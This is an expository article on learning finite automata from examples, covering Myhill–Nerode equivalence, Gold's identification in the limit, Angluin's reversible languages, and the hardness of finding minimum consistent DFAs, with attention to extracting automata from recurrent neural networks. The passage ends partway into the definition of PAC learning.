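# Learning finite automata from observed behaviour, and using them to explain neural sequence models

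## What is a finite automaton, and what does it mean to infer one from its behaviour?

Grammatical inference, or grammar induction, is the branch of machine learning that recovers a formal description of a set of strings from observations. The description is usually a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1950s, and efficient algorithms for some versions of it have existed since the 1980s. Engineers use these algorithms to model software whose source code they cannot see. More recently, the algorithms have also been used to extract small automata from trained neural networks to explain what the networks compute.

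### Strings, languages and machines

An alphabet is a non-empty finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of those symbols. The empty string, usually written ε, has no symbols but still counts as a string. A language is any set of strings over an alphabet. It may be infinite, and its strings need not mean anything.

The language "No bb" is the set of all strings over the alphabet {a, b} without two b's in a row. It includes ε, abab and baab, but not abba.

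A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ. For each state q and symbol x, the function gives exactly one next state δ(q, x), which is why the machine counts as deterministic. The DFA starts in the initial state, follows one transition per symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. Otherwise it rejects. The accepted strings make up the DFA's language, and a language is regular if some DFA has it as its language. For "no bb", three states are enough:

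| State | Strings that lead to it | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | no "bb" so far, last symbol not b | start | after-b | yes |
| after-b | no "bb" so far, last symbol b | start | dead | yes |
| dead | "bb" has occurred | dead | dead | no |

On abab the machine passes through start, after-b, start and after-b, and accepts. On abba it passes through start, after-b and dead, and stays in dead. Published diagrams often omit states like dead, from which no continuation is acceptable. *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022) follows this convention, so a drawing of the three-state "no bb" machine in its style would have only two circles.

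Some machines output more than a single accept or reject verdict. A Moore machine attaches an output symbol to each state, and a Mealy machine attaches one to each transition. A Moore machine with only two output symbols, accept and reject, is in effect a DFA that outputs accept or reject after every input symbol. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) uses this correspondence to carry results from one model to the other.

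### What a state is, seen from outside

The strings an automaton accepts do not fully determine its states, because many automata accept the same language. For example, we could split the start state of the "no bb" machine into two copies, "nothing read yet" and "last symbol a", and give both the same outgoing transitions. The resulting four-state machine accepts exactly the same strings, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two machines apart. Behaviour does determine the smallest machine that accepts the language. This follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s.

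The prefixes ε and b are both in the language "no bb". Appending b to each gives b, which is in the language, and bb, which is not. The string b is therefore a distinguishing suffix for this pair, meaning that appending it to one prefix gives a string in the language and appending it to the other does not. Any DFA for "no bb" must be in different states after ε and after b. If it were in the same state, a further b would lead to the same next state in both cases, and the DFA would accept both strings or reject both.

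The prefixes ε and a behave differently from that pair. Putting an a in front of a string neither creates a "bb" nor removes one, so whatever suffix follows, the verdict is the same. Two prefixes p and q are equivalent for a language L when this holds for every suffix s:

ps is in L if and only if qs is in L.

This relation sorts all strings into classes. For "no bb" there are three, matching the three descriptions in the table above. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language L is regular if and only if the number of classes is finite. In that case, the classes are the states of a DFA for L. The start state is the class of ε, the symbol x leads from the class of p to the class of px, and the accepting states are the classes whose members belong to L. The transitions are well defined because if a suffix s separated px from qx, the suffix xs would separate p from q. This is the minimal DFA,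 which has the fewest states of any DFA for L and is unique up to the naming of its states. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, credit the proof of minimality to Michael Rabin and Dana Scott.

A language with infinitely many classes has no DFA. Balanced parentheses are the standard example. A string with n unclosed brackets needs n closing brackets to balance it, so each nesting depth is a separate class, and there is no limit to the depth.

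For a regular language, the classes let us answer questions about hidden states by looking at verdicts. We can fill in the next table just by running a "no bb" machine on chosen strings. Each row is a prefix, and each middle column gives the verdict after appending a suffix.

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | accept | start |
| a | accept | accept | start |
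| b | accept | reject | after-b |
| ba | accept | accept | start |
| bb | reject | reject | dead |
| bba | reject | reject | dead |
| bbb | reject | reject | dead |

The rows show three different patterns of verdicts, so the machine has three states. The same rows give the transitions. For example, ba has the same pattern as ε, so reading an a in the state after-b leads back to start. Some strings occur twice in the table, so eleven verdicts determine the whole machine. The suffixes ε and b separate every pair of inequivalent prefixes, and *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) calls such a set of suffixes a characterization set. Dana Angluin's L*, the best-known learning algorithm, fills in a table of this kind. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) introduces L* as an application of the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

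A single distinguishing suffix proves that two prefixes lead to different states of the minimal DFA, but a single suffix can't prove that they lead to the same state, because the prefixes must get the same verdict with every one of infinitely many suffixes. For example, the eleven verdicts above fit "no bb", but they also fit a machine that behaves like "no bb" on strings of up to a thousand symbols and rejects all longer ones. Much of the theory of learning automata addresses this problem.

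Knowing a bound on the number of states removes the difficulty in principle. Suppose the minimal DFA has at most n states, with n at least 2. Sorting its states by their verdict on the empty suffix gives two groups, unless every state has the same verdict. Each later round allows suffixes one symbol longer and splits any group whose states now differ. Once a round splits no group, no later round can. At most n − 2 splits are possible after the first sorting, so suffixes of length up to n − 2 are enough to distinguish every pair of states. For three states that means length one, as in the table. Without such a bound, the learner is guessing that there are no differences beyond those it has seen.

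### Passive and active learning

A passive learner receives a fixed set of labelled strings, while an active learner chooses which strings to have labelled. Fernando and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that parses JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. The user suspects that the program departs from the official specification but has only the compiled file. A passive learner would work from valid and invalid examples, perhaps taken from the program's documentation, whereas an active learner would run the parser on strings it chose.

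Both passive and active learners need to do more than fit the examples. An automaton that accepts only the positive examples can always be built, but, as *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) points out, it generalises nothing. Requiring the smallest consistent automaton helps, but may not single out one language. Suppose the sample labels ε, a, b and ab as acceptable and bb as unacceptable. No two-state DFA fits these labels. The "no bb" machine fits them with three states, but so does a machine for a different language, "at most one b". A passive learner with only this sample has no grounds for preferring either. An active learner can ask about bab, which only the "no bb" machine accepts because it contains two b's but no "bb".

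*Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) notes that active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions, can require too many interactions with the system to be practical. In other settings, active learning is impossible. Dumitru and colleagues consider an observer who has the trace of a single execution and cannot reset the machine, and so must learn passively. This may happen in runtime monitoring or reverse engineering.

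### A recurrent network as a machine with too many states

A recurrent neural network (RNN) also reads a string symbol by symbol. It keeps a state vector h, a list of real numbers, and at each step it computes a new vector from the old one and the current symbol. In the oldest common design, the Elman network, the rule is

new h = tanh(W₁x + W₂h + c),

where x is a vector that encodes the symbol, and training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector c. Add a classifier that maps each state vector to accept or reject, and the result is an RNN acceptor. It has an initial state, a transition function and a verdict for every state, so Weiss and colleagues describe it as a deterministic, though possibly infinite, automaton. The vectors can be long. One network in the first version of their work, *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), had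 a state of 400 numbers.

A machine can have infinitely many state vectors and still compute a simple language. One example is a machine whose state is a single real number h, which starts at 0. As long as h is below 15/16, reading a changes h to h/4 and reading b changes it to h/4 + 3/4. Once h reaches 15/16, it no longer changes. The machine accepts when h is below 15/16. The strings b, ba, baa and baaa lead to 0.75, 0.1875, 0.046875 and about 0.012, and each further a produces a new value. Yet the machine computes "no bb", and its states fall into just three ranges, with all states in the same range accepting the same continuations. Prefixes in the start class give values below 0.25, those in the after-b class give values from 0.75 up to 0.8125, and those in the dead class give values of 0.9375 or more.

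The Myhill–Nerode theorem makes no assumption about the mechanism behind a language, so it applies to an RNN acceptor as it does to a compiled program. If the strings that the network accepts form a regular language, then a unique minimal DFA accepts the same strings, however many state vectors the network uses. However, some recurrent architectures can count, and Weiss and colleagues warn that a finite automaton may then be unable to represent the network's language.

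A trained network is unusually easy to study. Anyone who has it can run it on any string to see how it classifies that string, so they don't need to collect examples. They can also inspect its state vectors, which is seldom possible with a compiled parser. Extraction methods differ in how much they use this access.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose someone trains a network on examples of "no bb" and then extracts a DFA from it. There are now three classifiers of strings: the task T (the true "no bb" labels), the network N and the automaton A. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives the two measures by which one might grade the automaton:

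fidelity of A = 1 − Pr[A(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy of A = 1 − Pr[A(x) ≠ T(x)]

Here x is a string from a test set. Fidelity is agreement with the network, and accuracy is correctness on the task. Zhou observes that the two can conflict. Wherever the network makes a mistake, the automaton either reproduces it, which lowers accuracy, or corrects it, which lowers fidelity.

Which loss matters depends on why one wants the automaton. Someone who uses the network only as a step towards learning a language should prefer the automaton that gets the language right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, report cases in which the extracted rules outperform the networks they came from. For someone who wants to explain a system that already computes a language, outperforming the network is a defect, because the automaton leaves out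 errors that the explanation should show. Zhou complains that researchers had conflated these two aims, and *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) finds both in the work on recurrent networks, each with its own measure of success. Zhou would drop accuracy altogether when the aim is to explain. That seems right for grading the automaton, but it is still useful to compare a faithful automaton with the task, because the comparison shows where the network is wrong.

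Ordinary test sets are poor at separating fidelity from accuracy. On any set of strings, the two can differ by at most the network's error rate on that set, so they are equal when the network has a perfect score. Any difference then appears only on strings outside the test set. For example, the first version of Weiss and colleagues' paper describes a network that had 100% accuracy on both its training and test sets but accepted the word "acall", which was not in the language it was trained on.

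An automaton extracted from a network can also match it poorly even when the network is nearly always right. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested five kinds of recurrent network on the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages used as a standard benchmark. They flipped the labels of four training strings to keep the networks from being perfect. On the language of binary strings without "000", which is similar to "no bb", a design called MI-RNN was about 99% accurate, but the DFA extracted from it had a fidelity of only 0.69. On another grammar the same design was again about 99% accurate and the fidelity was 0.40, which means that the DFA can have been right on at most about 41% of the test strings. These figures come from a single trial. Fidelity rose when the extraction could distinguish more clusters of state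 vectors, so the fault probably lay more with the extraction than with the network.

Fidelity depends on which strings are tested, so a high score needs to be interpreted as carefully as a low one. Only 17,711 of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20 over {a, b} avoid "bb", so a one-state automaton that rejects everything agrees with a network that accepts exactly the strings without "bb" on 98.3% of all strings of that length.

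## Can the right automaton be identified from examples at all?

No finite set of tests can identify an automaton unless the tester already knows something about its size. Edward F. Moore proved this in 1956 in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. Moore's experimenter cannot open the machine but can feed it inputs and watch its outputs, choose each input based on earlier outputs, and even use several identical copies. Yet for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have produced exactly the same results, although a further experiment would tell the two apart.

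For any DFA and any finite experiment, a different DFA can be built that fits the same results. Let k be the length of the longest string in the experiment. The second machine runs the first one internally and also counts the symbols it has read, stopping the count at k + 1. While the count is at most k, it gives the first machine's verdict, and after that it gives the opposite one. The two machines therefore agree on every string in the experiment and disagree on every string longer than k. If the first has n states, n(k + 2) states are enough for the second. Sometimes fewer will do, and the machine described earlier, which departs from "no bb" only after a thousand symbols, needs 2,001. Few people would choose it over a three-state machine that fits the same tests, but the preference for the smaller machine comes from the experimenter, not from the data.

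Some methods for testing black boxes therefore assume a bound on the number of states, which makes a finite experiment sufficient. If two different languages each have a DFA with at most n states, they disagree on some string of at most 2n − 2 symbols. This follows from applying the earlier splitting argument to the states of both machines together. For n = 3 the limit is four symbols, and there are 31 strings over {a, b} within that limit. If a machine over {a, b} is known to have at most three states, testing it on those 31 strings is enough to establish whether it computes "no bb".

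### A learner that may change its mind

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a definition of learning, which he called identification in the limit, that does not require certainty after finitely many examples. The learner receives an endless sequence of examples and makes a guess after each, but nobody tells it whether a guess is right. It succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct guess and never changes it again. The lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021), which share their title with Gold's paper, compare the learner to a scientist, who may have to give up a hypothesis because of an observation but can never finally confirm one.

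More precisely, a presentation of a language L is an infinite sequence of examples x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and a learner M is an algorithm that turns any finite list of examples into an automaton. M identifies L in the limit if, for every presentation of L, there are a step N and an automaton A with language L such that

M(x₁, …, xᵢ) = A for all i > N.

M identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class. Identifying a single language is trivial, because a learner that always outputs the "no bb" machine identifies "no bb" without looking at any examples. The step N may depend on the language and the presentation, but M must be the same for all of them.

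Gold's results depend on what counts as an example. A text eventually lists every string in the language and no others. An informant eventually lists every string over the alphabet, each labelled as in the language or not. Both may list strings in any order and repeat them. An archive of files that a program has accepted is the beginning of a text. Anyone who can run the program, or a trained RNN acceptor, on any string can produce an informant by running it on all strings in order of length.

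### Learning from accepted and rejected strings

A single learner can identify every regular language from an informant. *Learning Algorithms*, by Björklund, Björklund and Martens, describes Gold's method, identification by enumeration, which goes through a list of all candidates, starting with the smallest.

For DFAs over {a, b} such a list is easy to make, because there are finitely many automata of each size. With a fixed start state, n states allow n^(2n) ways of drawing the transitions and 2ⁿ choices of accepting states, so there are 2 automata with one state, 64 with two and 5,832 with three. Listing them in order of size gives every DFA a finite position in A₁, A₂, A₃, …. After each new example, the learner searches the list from the beginning and guesses the first automaton that correctly labels every string seen so far.

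To see that this works, let L be the target language and let Aₖ be the first automaton in the list that accepts exactly L. Each earlier automaton accepts a different language, so it misclassifies at least one string. Choose one such string for each of these k − 1 automata. An informant eventually lists every string, so at some step all the chosen strings have appeared with their labels. From then on, every automaton before Aₖ contradicts the data, while Aₖ never does because the labels are correct. The learner therefore guesses Aₖ at that step and every later one. Because the list is ordered by size, Aₖ is the minimal DFA for L. The chosen strings with their labels form a characteristic sample for this learner, meaning a set of examples from which it returns the target no matter which other correctly labelled examples are added.

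Suppose the target is "no bb" and the informant presents strings in order of length. The learner starts with the one-state automaton that accepts everything, and keeps it through the first six strings (ε, a, b, aa, ab and ba) because all are labelled "accepted". The seventh, bb, is labelled "rejected". No two-state automaton fits these seven labels, so the learner moves on to three states. It may first try other three-state automata, such as the one for "at most one b", but it must reach "no bb" by the 31st example, because by then it has seen every string of up to four symbols.

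The argument applies not only to automata but to any family of descriptions that a program can list and check against a finite sample. Björklund and colleagues note that it covers even the primitive recursive languages, which are those a program can decide using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. These include the language of balanced parentheses, which no DFA can recognise. If a trained network's language is regular, this learner will reach the minimal DFA for it after seeing the network's answers to enough strings.

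### Learning from accepted strings alone

The same learner fails on a text. The one-state automaton that accepts everything is consistent with any list of accepted strings, so the learner guesses it early and no later string rules it out. Another learner could guess exactly the set of strings seen so far. Shafer shows that this identifies every finite language, because the guess is correct once every string in the language has appeared. On an infinite language, this second learner never stops changing its guess.

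Gold proved that no learner can identify a class from text if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Suppose, for contradiction, that a learner M can. Let L be an infinite language in the class, and let w₁, w₂, w₃, … be its strings, each listed once. The following steps produce a text for L on which M never settles.

1. Present w₁ again and again. An endless repetition of w₁ is a text for the finite language {w₁}, which is in the class. After some number of repetitions M must therefore guess {w₁}.
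2. As soon as it does, switch to w₂ and repeat that. The strings presented so far, followed by w₂ forever, would be a text for {w₁, w₂}, which is also in the class. M must therefore guess {w₁, w₂} at some point.
3. Switch to w₃ until M guesses {w₁, w₂, w₃}, then to w₄, and continue in this way without end.

The resulting sequence contains every string of L and no other string, so it is a text for L. But M's guess changes infinitely often on this text, which contradicts the assumption that M identifies L.

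The regular languages are such a class. Every finite language is regular, because a prefix tree acceptor, the tree-shaped automaton with one state for each prefix of the language's strings, accepts exactly those strings once it has a dead state for all others. "No bb" is an infinite regular language. So no learner can identify all regular languages from accepted strings alone. The proof does not use the assumption that M is an algorithm, so unlimited computing power would not help.

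This trick fails with an informant. An informant for {w₁} must eventually label w₂ "rejected", and M can wait for that label before it guesses {w₁}. After that, the sequence can no longer turn into a presentation of L, because L contains w₂.

Shafer gives another proof of the theorem that shows more clearly how a learner goes wrong. If M identifies L from text, then some finite list of strings from L must lock M onto L, so that no further strings from L will change its guess. Otherwise, one could take a text for L and keep inserting strings from L that change M's guess, giving a text for L on which M never settles. But the strings in the locking list themselves form a finite language. If that language is the target, and the text gives the locking list and then repeats one of its strings forever, M still guesses L, an over-generalisation that no accepted string can correct.

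Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that over-generalisation is essentially the only obstacle. A finite set T of strings from a language L is a telltale for L if no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. A class is identifiable from text if and only if every language in it has a telltale and a program can enumerate these sets. In the class of regular languages, the language "no bb" has no telltale, because any finite set of its strings is itself a smaller regular language.

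### Reversible languages

A restricted class can have telltales even if it contains many infinite languages. Angluin (1982), in *Inference of reversible languages*, gave a classic example, the reversible languages. The simplest of these are the zero-reversible languages. Makinen (2000), in *On inferring zero-reversible languages*, defines them by a DFA, with dead states left out, that has at most one accepting state and in which no two different states lead to the same state on the same symbol. Latteux, Roos and colleagues describe reversible languages as those with a DFA whose reverse is also deterministic.

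Accepted strings are much more informative when the language is zero-reversible. If u₁v and u₂v are both in such a language, then u₁ and u₂ are equivalent. A single shared suffix therefore proves that two prefixes are equivalent, which it cannot do in an arbitrary regular language.

Take the language of strings over {a, b} with an even number of b's, and suppose the learner has seen only ε, a, bb and bab. All four are accepted, so with v empty they must lead to the same state, which we can call "even". The prefixes b and ba both become accepted strings when a further b follows, so they also lead to a single state, "odd". The sample now supplies all the transitions:

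| State | Prefixes in the sample | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | ε, a, bb, bab | even | odd | yes |
| odd | b, ba | odd | even | no |

This is the minimal DFA for the language, and the learner found it from four accepted strings and no rejected ones. Angluin's algorithm does the same in general, by starting with a prefix tree acceptor and merging states until the automaton is zero-reversible. The resulting automaton accepts the smallest zero-reversible language that contains the sample, so it never accepts a string that the target lacks. Makinen describes the algorithm's running time as only slightly worse than linear and gives a linear-time method that produces larger grammars.

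"No bb" is not zero-reversible, because ε and b are both accepted but are not equivalent. It does satisfy a weaker condition, k-reversibility, for k = 1. In a k-reversible language, two prefixes with a common accepted continuation are equivalent if they also share their last k symbols. "No bb" is 1-reversible because the last symbol of a prefix without "bb" determines its state. For each k, Angluin gives an algorithm that identifies the k-reversible languages from accepted strings, so a learner given k = 1 can identify "no bb" without any rejected strings.

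The learner has to know k. Every finite language is k-reversible once k is at least the length of its longest string, because if two different prefixes share their last k symbols, at least one is longer than k and so has no accepted continuation. The class of languages that are k-reversible for some k therefore contains all finite languages as well as infinite ones, so by Gold's theorem it cannot be learned from text. Angluin's algorithm for this larger class also uses rejected strings.

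Gold's texts partly model a child who hears correct sentences but few explicit corrections. Johnson (2004) reports that people often take Gold's theorem as the mathematical form of an argument that children must have an innate ability specific to language. The theorem shows that a learner given no rejected strings cannot succeed on every language in too rich a class, but not that whatever narrows the class must be innate or specific to language. It also requires the learner to succeed on every possible text, including one that an opponent has designed around the learner's guesses.

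### What identification in the limit leaves out

A learner can identify a language without being able to confirm that it has. Moore showed that this is unavoidable for regular languages of unknown size, even with an informant. The next example may contradict a guess that fits all the previous ones, so any learner that declares its guess final after finitely many examples will be wrong for some target.

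The definition also doesn't limit how much data a learner may need. An informant for "no bb" may begin with a billion strings on which "no bb" and "at most one b" agree, and a learner that prefers the second language will be wrong throughout. It still counts as successful if it eventually settles on the right answer, and so does a learner that ignores its first billion examples and guesses at random until then.

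How often a string appears makes no difference in Gold's model either. Shafer contrasts this with children who say "goed" for a while and then stop, though hardly anyone corrects them. A plausible explanation is that they hear "go" constantly and "goed" almost never, and treat its rarity as evidence against it. This reasoning requires an assumption about how likely the examples are. PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s, makes such an assumption and requires the learner to achieve a small error with high probability.

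Gold's definition also sets no limit on computing time. The enumeration above contains about 10⁵⁸ specifications of twenty-state automata over {a, b}, and more than 10⁴⁰ remain even if automata that differ only in the names of their states are counted once. Identification by enumeration may have to reject most of them before it reaches a twenty-state target, but it still succeeds under Gold's definition.

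## Why is it hard to learn an automaton from a given set of examples?

Identification by enumeration is slow because it tries candidates one at a time. Whether a much faster method exists depends on the learner's task. The learner may have to find the smallest DFA that fits a given sample, or it may only have to predict the labels of further strings, in which case it can use any program that predicts well, even one that doesn't resemble an automaton. Both tasks appear to be intractable in the worst case, but the proofs rest on different assumptions, and some languages are hard to learn in one sense and easy in the other.

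### The smallest automaton that fits a sample

The minimum consistent DFA problem is to find a DFA with as few states as possible that accepts every string in one given finite set and rejects every string in another. The prefix tree acceptor for the strings to accept is always consistent, but it can have about as many states as the sample has symbols, so it does little more than store the data.

Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993), distinguish this problem from DFA minimisation, which starts from a DFA and finds the smallest one with the same language. Minimisation has fast algorithms, but applying one to the prefix tree acceptor may not give the smallest DFA consistent with the sample. In the earlier sample, ε, a, b and ab are acceptable and bb is not. The smallest DFA that accepts exactly those four strings has four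 states, while the "no bb" machine fits the sample with three because it also accepts strings outside the sample. The gap can be very large on larger samples. A learner can choose the label of every unseen string, and the hard part is choosing labels that allow a small machine.

"Hard" has a precise meaning in complexity theory. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a constant times a fixed power of its input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Deciding whether some DFA with at most m states fits a sample is in NP, because an algorithm can check a proposed DFA in polynomial time by running it on the sample. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if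 it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

The standard references for the NP-hardness of the minimum consistent DFA problem are papers that Gold and Angluin published in 1978. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf discovered in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) that both papers are about Mealy machines, which can need fewer states than DFAs. For example, recognising the binary strings that end in 0 takes two states in a DFA but only one in a Mealy machine. Lingg and colleagues also found that a 2010 textbook and a 2015 article had adapted Gold's proof to DFAs over two symbols incorrectly. These proofs turn a logical formula into a sample that should have a consistent DFA of a certain small size only if some assignment of truth values satisfies the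 formula. For the 2015 version, Lingg and colleagues found an unsatisfiable formula with four variables whose sample had a consistent DFA of that size. The theorem was still true, and they supplied a correct proof.

### A reduction from graph colouring

A simpler proof uses graph colouring. A graph is a set of vertices with edges between some pairs of them, and a K-colouring gives each vertex one of K colours so that vertices joined by an edge have different colours. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that deciding whether a graph has a K-colouring is NP-complete. *Minimal consistent DFA from sample strings* (Zhang, 2020) shows how to turn any graph into a sample whose smallest consistent DFA shows how many colours the graph needs. The version below is a slight modification by Dumitru and colleagues.

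Number the vertices v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, and write eᵢⱼ for the edge between vᵢ and vⱼ, with i smaller than j. The alphabet has one symbol for each vertex and one for each edge. The sample consists of the following strings:

- the empty string ε, labelled "accept";
- each vertex symbol vᵢ on its own, labelled "reject";
- for each edge eᵢⱼ, the string vᵢeᵢⱼ, labelled "accept", and the string vⱼeᵢⱼ, labelled "reject".

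Each edge symbol is then a distinguishing suffix for the two vertices at its ends, so a consistent DFA must be in different states after reading them. For a triangle, with three vertices and an edge between every two, the sample has ten strings:

| Accept | Reject |
|---|---|
| ε, v₁e₁₂, v₁e₁₃, v₂e₂₃ | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₂e₁₂, v₃e₁₃, v₃e₂₃ |

A triangle has a colouring with three colours, say red for v₁, green for v₂ and blue for v₃. The colours become the states of a DFA, together with a start state:

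| State | Next state on vertex symbols | Next state on edge symbols | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | v₁: red, v₂: green, v₃: blue | any | yes |
| red | any | e₁₂: start, e₁₃: start, e₂₃: any | no |
| green | any | e₁₂: green, e₂₃: start, e₁₃: any | no |
| blue | any | e₁₃: blue, e₂₃: blue, e₁₂: any | no |

"Any" marks transitions that no string in the sample uses. These four states label all ten strings correctly.

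Three states are not enough. The DFA accepts ε, so its start state is accepting and at most two states are rejecting. All three vertex symbols must lead from the start to rejecting states, so at least two of them lead to the same one. Suppose v₁ and v₃ do. Then v₁e₁₃ and v₃e₁₃ also lead to the same state, which would have to be both accepting and rejecting. The same contradiction arises for any other pair, because every two vertices of the triangle share an edge.

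The argument works for every graph. Given a K-colouring, we can build a DFA with an accepting start state and one rejecting state per colour. The symbol vᵢ leads from the start to the state for its colour, and eᵢⱼ leads from the colour of vᵢ back to the start and from the colour of vⱼ to itself. These transitions never conflict, because the two ends of an edge have different colours. Conversely, a consistent DFA with at most K + 1 states has at most K rejecting states, and we can colour each vertex by the rejecting state to which its symbol leads. The ends of every edge get different colours, since the edge symbol separates them. A graph therefore has a K-colouring exactly when its sample has a consistent DFA with at most K + 1 states. The sample has only 1 + |V| + 2|E| strings for |V| vertices and |E| edges, so a fast algorithm for finding the smallest consistent DFA would also give a fast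 algorithm for graph colouring.

The difficulty comes from pairs of prefixes that the sample does not separate. If we add a fourth vertex, v₄, to the triangle, with an edge only to v₁, no suffix in the sample separates v₄ from v₂ or from v₃, yet v₂ and v₃ must lead to different states. The learner has to put v₄ with one of them or give it a state of its own, and in a large graph an early choice may force extra states much later. A learner that knew the whole language would not face this choice, because two prefixes that are both equivalent to a third are equivalent to each other, so the states are the equivalence classes.

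Conversely, learning a DFA can be expressed as a graph colouring problem. Each prefix in the sample is a vertex, and its colour is the state it reaches. Prefixes with a distinguishing suffix need different colours. Because a DFA is deterministic, if two prefixes share a colour, their extensions by the same symbol must also share one. Ordinary graph colouring has no such rule, but *Regular Inference as Vertex Coloring* (2012) gives a complete translation into vertex colouring and identifies these equality constraints as what greatly complicates the translation.

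### Two symbols and a single run

Zhang's alphabet grows with the graph, which is unrealistic for most applications. Pitt and Warmuth credit Angluin with a proof that, when the alphabet may grow, it is NP-hard to decide even whether any two-state DFA fits a sample. Over {a, b} the same question is easy, because there are only 64 two-state automata to try. For a fixed alphabet, the hardness therefore has to come from the number of states.

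Dumitru and colleagues reduce graph colouring to finding a small consistent DFA over the alphabet {0, 1}. They write vertices and edges as short binary codes and put a long block of L zeros between them. The sample labels every prefix of the resulting strings. After a vertex code, the DFA must reject until it has read all L zeros and then accept. It would lose count if it reused a state within the block, so it needs a chain of more than L states. Two vertices can share a chain only if they can share a colour. If L exceeds 4|V| + 2|E|⌈log₂|E|⌉, the chains contain more states than the rest of the DFA, and the graph has a K-colouring exactly when some consistent DFA has fewer than (K + 1)L states. For the triangle, L = 25 is long enough, and the sample has a consistent DFA with fewer than 100 states but none with fewer than 75.

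The proof then joins all the strings into one, inserting before each an even longer block of N zeros. The machine must accept after every zero in the block except the last, where it must reject. A DFA with fewer than 2N states has room for only one chain of states that does this, so every such block resets it to the same state. The problem therefore remains NP-complete even when the sample consists of all the prefixes of a single binary string. Unless P = NP, someone who observes a single execution, and sees whether the machine accepts or rejects after every symbol, still can't efficiently find the smallest machine consistent with those observations.

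### Automata that are only roughly the smallest

The problem remains hard even if the DFA may be somewhat larger than necessary. Li and Vazirani showed in 1988 that guaranteeing a DFA within 9/8 of the minimum size is NP-hard. Pitt and Warmuth proved a much stronger result. If opt is the number of states in the smallest consistent DFA, then for every constant k, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent DFA with fewer than optᵏ states, unless P = NP. This holds even if the algorithm can return a regular expression or a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several transitions from a state for the same symbol. Dumitru and colleagues extend the result to samples that label all the prefixes of a set of binary strings. The question is open for a single string, and their construction cannot settle it, because its samples always have an easily described DFA less than twice as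 large as the smallest.

In the worst case, an efficient algorithm can guarantee hardly any improvement on the prefix tree acceptor, which simply stores the sample. If the strings contain n bits in total, this acceptor has at most about n states. Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014) proved in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* that, for every constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish samples with a consistent DFA of nᵋ states from samples for which every consistent DFA has at least n¹⁻ᵋ states. With ε = 0.1 and a sample of ten billion bits, these numbers are ten and one billion, although the theorem concerns growth as n increases and does not apply to any particular n.

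### Complete samples

The problem becomes easy when the sample has no gaps. In 1973 Boris Trakhtenbrot and Janis Barzdin published a polynomial-time algorithm for samples that contain every string up to some length. The following procedure shows why completeness helps:

1. Keep a list of prefixes that stand for states, beginning with ε.
2. Take the listed prefixes in order of length. For each prefix u and symbol x, compare ux with every prefix on the list, using all suffixes for which the sample labels both resulting strings.
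3. If some listed prefix always has the same label as ux, let the transition from u on x lead to it. Otherwise add ux to the list as a new state.

Every two prefixes on the list have a distinguishing suffix in the sample, so no consistent DFA can have fewer states. The resulting DFA also fits the sample. A complete sample contains a label for every string up to the maximum length, so a longer prefix has labels for a shorter range of suffixes. If the longer prefix agrees with a shorter one throughout that range, and the shorter one agrees with a third, then the first and third also agree on that range. In the graph samples, v₄ agreed with both v₂ and v₃ only because the strings that might have separated them were missing.

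The algorithm takes polynomial time in the size of the sample, but complete samples are huge. Two different languages with n-state DFAs may agree on all strings shorter than 2n − 2, which suggests that a sample must include strings of that length to be sure of identifying the target. For twenty states over {a, b}, this is 38 symbols, and there are about 550 billion strings up to that length. Pitt and Warmuth report Angluin's proof that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fixed fraction of the strings is missing. Zhang found a condition weaker than completeness that still allows a polynomial-time algorithm, provided the sample contains every prefix of its strings. Other algorithms need only a characteristic sample for the particular target, which can be much smaller, and they often do well on random automata, as the next section describes.

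### Probably approximately correct learning

Someone who wants to predict how a black box will treat the next string may not care whether the hypothesis is the smallest possible, or even whether it is an automaton. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, Valiant's model from 1984, makes this aim precise. An unknown probability distribution D generates strings independently, and the target c labels them. The learner receives these labelled strings together with two numbers between 0 and 1, the error ε and the failure probability δ. (This ε is unrelated to the empty string.) With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a hypothesis h with

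Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] < ε,

where x is a new string from D. It has to succeed for every target in the class and every distribution, in time polynomial in the size of the target, the length of the strings, 1/ε and 1/δ.

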